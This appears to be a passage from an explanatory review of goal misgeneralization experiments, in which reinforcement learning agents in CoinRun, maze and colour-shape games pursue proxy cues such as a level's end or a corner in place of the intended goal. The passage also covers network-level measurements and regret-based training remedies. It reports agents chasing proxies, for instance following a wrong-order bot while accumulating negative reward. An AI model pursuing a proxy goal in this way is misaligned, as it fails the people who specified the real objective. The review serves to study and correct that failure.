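Suppose a maze has 100 open squares and the cheese is in a random one. An agent that heads for the corner will nearly always end up there, while a confused agent might do so once in 100 mazes. Both usually miss the cheese, so a miss hardly helps to tell them apart. Arriving at the corner is about 100 times as likely for the corner-seeking agent, so three arrivals in three mazes favour that explanation by a factor of about a million. In practice the factor would be smaller, since a confused agent that still drifts up and to the right will reach the corner more often. Researchers therefore need a base rate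 for the predicted mistake as well as for success.

Researchers also need to record whether an agent pursued the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept separate scores for the true goal and the proxy. In the corner maze, an agent earned a point on the proxy score when it first reached the corner. Agents that had rarely or never trained on levels that distinguished the two goals scored high on the proxy and low on the true goal, whereas an agent that could not navigate the maze would have scored low on both.

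The ordinary score is enough to detect that an agent is following the wrong cue when doing so scores worse than acting at random, as with the misleading lamp in the lamp game. Shah and colleagues studied an agent in a three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. The team then replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and accumulated negative rewards, even though its input included its past rewards. Random movement would usually have earned 0 or 1. When the team instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent merely got stuck near the top of the map.

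### Measurements inside a maze network

The cheese experiments show where an agent goes but not how its network selects actions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In that network's training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

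The team first studied the network's behaviour when the cheese was elsewhere. A mouse on its way to the corner often comes across the cheese by accident, a problem also found in CoinRun, so they counted only mazes with a decision square, a junction where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 such mazes, so this network had not simply learned to go to the corner. Two other networks, trained with the cheese in a single square or a two-by-two region, did not pursue it outside the corner region, which agrees with the original experiment.

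Three distances helped predict when the mouse would go for the cheese. It was less likely to do so if the cheese was far from the top right corner, if the route from the decision square was long, or if the cheese was far from the decision square in a straight line. Together they predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distance from the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because the mouse can't walk through walls, so only the number of steps should matter.

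The researchers next examined the network's internal activity about halfway between input and output, where it consists of 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. By inspecting the channels, the researchers found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was. The network therefore detects cheese outside the corner region, so failure to recognize the cheese is probably not why the mouse passes it by. This distinguishes the maze network from the Breakout agents that could no longer play when the paddle and ball turned red.

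A channel can track the cheese without affecting any move, so the researchers tested the 11 channels by replacing their activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The network's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour, mostly through the position of the cheese. They also seem to carry other information, since the 11% figure should otherwise have been close to zero.

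A broader measure gave weaker results. Averaged over every square of 30 mazes, the move probabilities changed by 1.26% when the activity of the 11 channels came from a maze with the cheese in a random place, and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's position made little difference. The team acknowledges that the contrast is smaller than one would expect if the first 11 channels depended only on the cheese.

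The researchers then tried to steer the mouse. They removed the cheese and set one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network to a high value, at the point corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often went there. To measure the effect, they took the shortest path to the square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its t moves:

P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

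In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 when the team edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a path of ten moves, these values correspond to only a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance, respectively, of reaching the target without a wrong step.

Putting real cheese on the target square steered the mouse better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that they had not found every part of the network that responds to the cheese. Without the behavioural comparison, the 11 channels might have seemed to fully explain how the network pursues cheese.

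Other edits were also hard to interpret. The team recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. If either edit simply changed the strength of a goal, it should have worked in both directions.

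A later post on the Alignment Forum, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the same network closer to its output. Channel 73 was strongly active when the mouse should go right. When the cheese was in its usual region and the channel was strongly active at a decision square, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, and going right led to the cheese in 98% of cases. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98% of cases, but this led to the cheese in only 33%. The channel still had the same link to the mouse's move but no longer responded reliably to the cheese's location.

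Channel 121 did the same for moving up. The post's author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, and the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before. The improvement matched the author's prediction and shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. It is weaker evidence that the channel represents the top right corner as a goal, because the mouse starts in the bottom left and rarely needs to go up to reach cheese in the bottom right, so removing any upward push would help. A useful comparison would be to put the cheese in the top left corner, so that the mouse needs to go up but not right. Zeroing channel 121 should then make it find the cheese less often, and zeroing channel 73 should have the opposite effect.

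## Training many agents on levels that separate the cues to different degrees

Moving the coin in CoinRun shows that a trained agent runs past it, but not why the agent learned to. A likely cause is that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. To check this, researchers can train many agents that differ only in how often the coin is somewhere else during training, then test them all on the same variant. If agents go for the coin more when they were trained on more of these levels, the shortcut of running to the right-hand end depends on the correlation between the two cues. One failed test can't establish that, because a network that is bad at recognizing coins might also run past them, whatever levels it trained on.

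Let α be the share of training levels in which following the proxy lowers reward. If the total reward on each level is between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly falls short of the best possible average by at most α. Training rarely finds exactly the best policy, so suppose it stops at one whose average reward is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, the policies at which training could stop include one that pursues the proxy perfectly. In the lamp game, α is 0.02, so a training run that stops at 98% of the maximum score may still produce a policy that follows the lamp. They prove only that this can happen, so experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

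### Coins and cheese in more places

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the training levels. A share of 2% was enough to make agents go for the coin far more often in the test, and larger shares raised the rate further. The team tested no shares between zero and 2%, so the smallest share that works is unknown.

It is surprising that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of levels was enough. In the baseline measured by Armstrong and colleagues, a player that ignored the coin still ran into about half of the randomly placed ones. At that rate, having random coins in 2% of levels would reduce such a player's reward by only about 1%, too little to distinguish from the normal variation between training runs. One possible reason it was enough is that when the agent reaches the wall without the coin, the level continues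 until time runs out, so these levels may supply much more than 2% of its experience.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. They used another training method, V-MPO, and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The possible coin positions were spaced at intervals of 10% of the level's length, from some starting point to the right-hand end. When these positions covered the rightmost 20% of the level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere. That range has only three positions, including the end itself, so a third of the training levels still had the coin in its usual place.

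An agent that ran to the last fifth of the level and only then looked for the coin would also have earned full reward on those levels. It would have failed the test, but training did not produce such an agent. By contrast, the agents trained with the coin always at the end earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

In the maze, by contrast, the agents do seem to have learned something like "go to the top right, then look for the cheese". Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region at the top right and widened the region in steps from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

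Perhaps coins are easier to generalize because the CoinRun screen scrolls with the player, so a coin looks much the same at any point in a level. The maze stays still, so cheese at the bottom left appears in a part of the image where the network never had to find any. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network that Mini and colleagues examined had trained with cheese in a five-by-five region, yet some of its channels responded to cheese all over the maze.

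In the game with apples, shields and monsters, agents' behavior also depended on the length of the training episodes. The agent that kept collecting useless shields had trained on 25-step episodes. When Shah and colleagues lengthened the episodes to 100 steps, so that agents also saw boards without monsters, the agents behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps.

### Yellow gem or red line?

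To find out whether an agent uses colour or shape, researchers can offer it a choice between objects that each match the training goal in one respect. They can't move these cues apart, as they can a coin and a wall, because every object has both a colour and a shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on yellow lines, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

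With 102 trials, the margin of error is about six percentage points, but this covers only the behavior of one trained agent. It doesn't measure how often training on yellow lines produces agents that prefer yellow gems. To study this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

The researchers found a flaw in the original comparison before they examined the agents' preferences. The game shrinks the image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the network receives it, which made line objects disappear about half of the time but gems only about 20%. The original agent may sometimes have gone to the gem because the line had disappeared from the image. The researchers redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which also cut the training time on a graphics processor from about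 40 hours to 40 minutes.

The researchers could then train 100 agents for each set-up, identical except for the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Each agent played 1,000 test levels. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of levels as a full preference.

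Most of the agents trained on a yellow line strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most of them still reached an object quickly, so confusion doesn't explain why their preferences differed.

The explanation seems to be that the network receives separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the red channel barely detects a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that uses the green channel detects both objects and can choose the one with the familiar shape. The first agent appears to follow colour and the second shape, but they may differ only in the channel they happened to learn from.

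If this explanation is right, an agent that relies on the green channel should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with 100 new agents on a plain black background. The agents split about evenly between the red and green lines, and this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line. The green channel therefore matters a good deal, but reliance on it can't explain why one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

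Some preferences were very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, just one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained ten agents would have a 98% chance of not seeing one like it.

### Minimax-regret training

Colour and shape coincided in every training level of those experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead controlled how often the cues diverged in the three games described earlier (cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests). They varied the share of levels in which the proxy fails from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. Under ordinary training, which draws levels at random from the mix, agents pursued the proxy in the corner game and in keys and chests until the share reached about 10%, and in the dish game until it reached 1%.

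The cheese and the dish play symmetrical parts in the dish game, except that the network received the dish's position in six identical layers and the cheese's in one. When each had a single layer, even ordinary training worked fairly well if the two were rarely separated. Adding layers for the dish made agents much more likely to pursue it, although the levels stayed the same. This supports the idea that agents pick up a proxy when it is easier to learn than the real goal.

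Longer training helped a little. In the dish game with a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past 200 million steps. At smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training were not enough.

The team's proposed remedy is to look for the levels where the proxy fails and train on those more often. It relies on regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level θ and what the current policy π earns there:

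G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose the cheese is ten steps away and each step multiplies later rewards by 0.999. The best possible return is then 0.999⁹, or about 0.991. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is about 0.991. If the cheese is in the corner and the mouse takes a shortest route there, its regret is zero. Levels with high regret therefore show that the mouse is heading for the corner rather than the cheese.

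Looking for levels with low scores would not work as well, because in some levels the mouse cannot reach the cheese. When the researchers tried it in the corner game, these unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the training store in most runs, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Unsolvable levels have zero regret because the agent's return and the best possible return are both zero.

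Minimax-regret training is meant to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all possible mixes of levels. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on any mix, including one in which the cues always diverge. This guarantee assumes that training can reach the levels where the proxy fails and that the reward is correct there.

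Actual methods only approximate this. Prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also adds edited copies of stored levels, for example with a wall moved. Both methods require the best possible return in each level, which the researchers either approximated with the highest return the agent had achieved there or calculated exactly with a path-finding program. The exact calculation is practical only in simple games.

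In the corner game, every regret-based method learned to pursue the cheese when it was out of place in 1% of training levels, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, the smallest being 0.001%. In the corner game, a run of 200 million steps generates about 1.6 million levels, so only around 16 of them would have the cheese out of place at that share. ACCEL can succeed with so few because it fills its store of levels with variations on them.

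The weaker methods failed when levels that separate the cues were rare. A method can replay such a level only after the level has appeared in training and the method has identified it as useful. If the share of these levels is zero, there are none to replay. ACCEL succeeded at a share of zero when the researchers allowed its edits to move the cheese, but in that case the editing program supplied the missing levels.

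In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's own best returns. An agent seldom does well by chance in a level with only three chests, so ACCEL underestimated the best possible return, and therefore the regret, on the levels that could have corrected the agent. In the corner game, even some of the successful agents still missed the cheese on individual squares.

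### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young varied the goal and the order in which agents learned to reach different goals. They trained 12 agents on one object each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then made 96 copies of these agents and trained each copy on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The tests used 276 pairs of objects, each in 100 mazes, and some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

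Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, the reverse of what the test with the yellow gem suggested, but this varied widely. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, whereas one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, attracted agents least. Whether these networks prefer colour or shape probably depends on the particular colour and shape and on how the network processes them.

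Earlier goals also left traces. After the second stage, agents were still attracted to features that only the first goal had. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new one. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a weight and an object's value v is the sum of its features' weights. The probability that the agent reaches the object, when it is the only one in the maze, is

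eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Training on an object raises the weights of its features until v reaches a fixed target. In the simplest version, all weights start at 0, the target is 1 and every feature learns equally fast:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. The remaining 0.5 is split equally between red and the cross shape, so the shape ends up with half the weight it would have had without the earlier training. The real agents followed the same pattern. Some showed no drop in reward when the goal changed because they were already pursuing one of the new goal's features, which left them little reason to learn another.

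In the full model, features can gain weight at different speeds and affect one another in different ways. The model uses the same 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents, the original 108 plus 190 that trained with a worthless second object in the maze. The table gives the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Tested on held-out training histories | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
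|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

When fitted to all the agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of the pairs with a clear preference, compared with 77.3% for a model that used only the last stage of training. The 87.7% figure comes from the data used to fit the model, but the error hardly grew on held-out training histories, so the model had not just overfit. What an agent had trained on was much more useful for prediction than the order of training, although order clearly affected agents whose two goals shared a feature.

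Each training history produced only one agent. Averaging over many histories smooths out the luck of individual runs, but luck can still make the prediction for a particular agent wrong. Some of the remaining mismatch may be due to the kind of luck that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, and repeating the runs would show how much. All the agents also used the same type of network in the same kind of maze.

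### From many agents to one

If researchers change only the training mix, a consistent difference between groups of agents must come from the mix. The CoinRun results therefore show that the coin's fixed position caused the shortcut. How it did so is less clear, because adding random coins both makes agents lose more reward by running past the coin and familiarizes them with coins in the middle of a level. With random coins in training, the test is no longer zero-shot, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity alone. Familiarity is unlikely to explain all of it, since most of the coin positions in Shah and colleagues' test were still new to the agents.

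The results don't establish a safe level of correlation between cues for other games. Separating the cues in two per cent of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, while the corner maze needed about ten per cent. In the dish game, changing only the encoding could shift the threshold.

Such experiments can estimate how likely a finished agent is to follow the proxy, but they can't show whether it does. If 90 out of 100 retrained agents follow the proxy, another agent from the same process has about a 90% chance of following it too. Running that agent on a variant is far better evidence, and the only way to find out whether it is an exception. If nobody can repeat the training because the levels or the computing time are no longer available, even the estimate is impossible.

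In Pong, for example, researchers could train agents on various mixtures of the normal game and LazyEnemy to find out how loosely the opponent must follow the ball before agents learn to watch the ball itself. This would show how training on Pong affects which cue agents learn, but not which cue an existing network uses. Retraining an agent without the opponent did not show that either.
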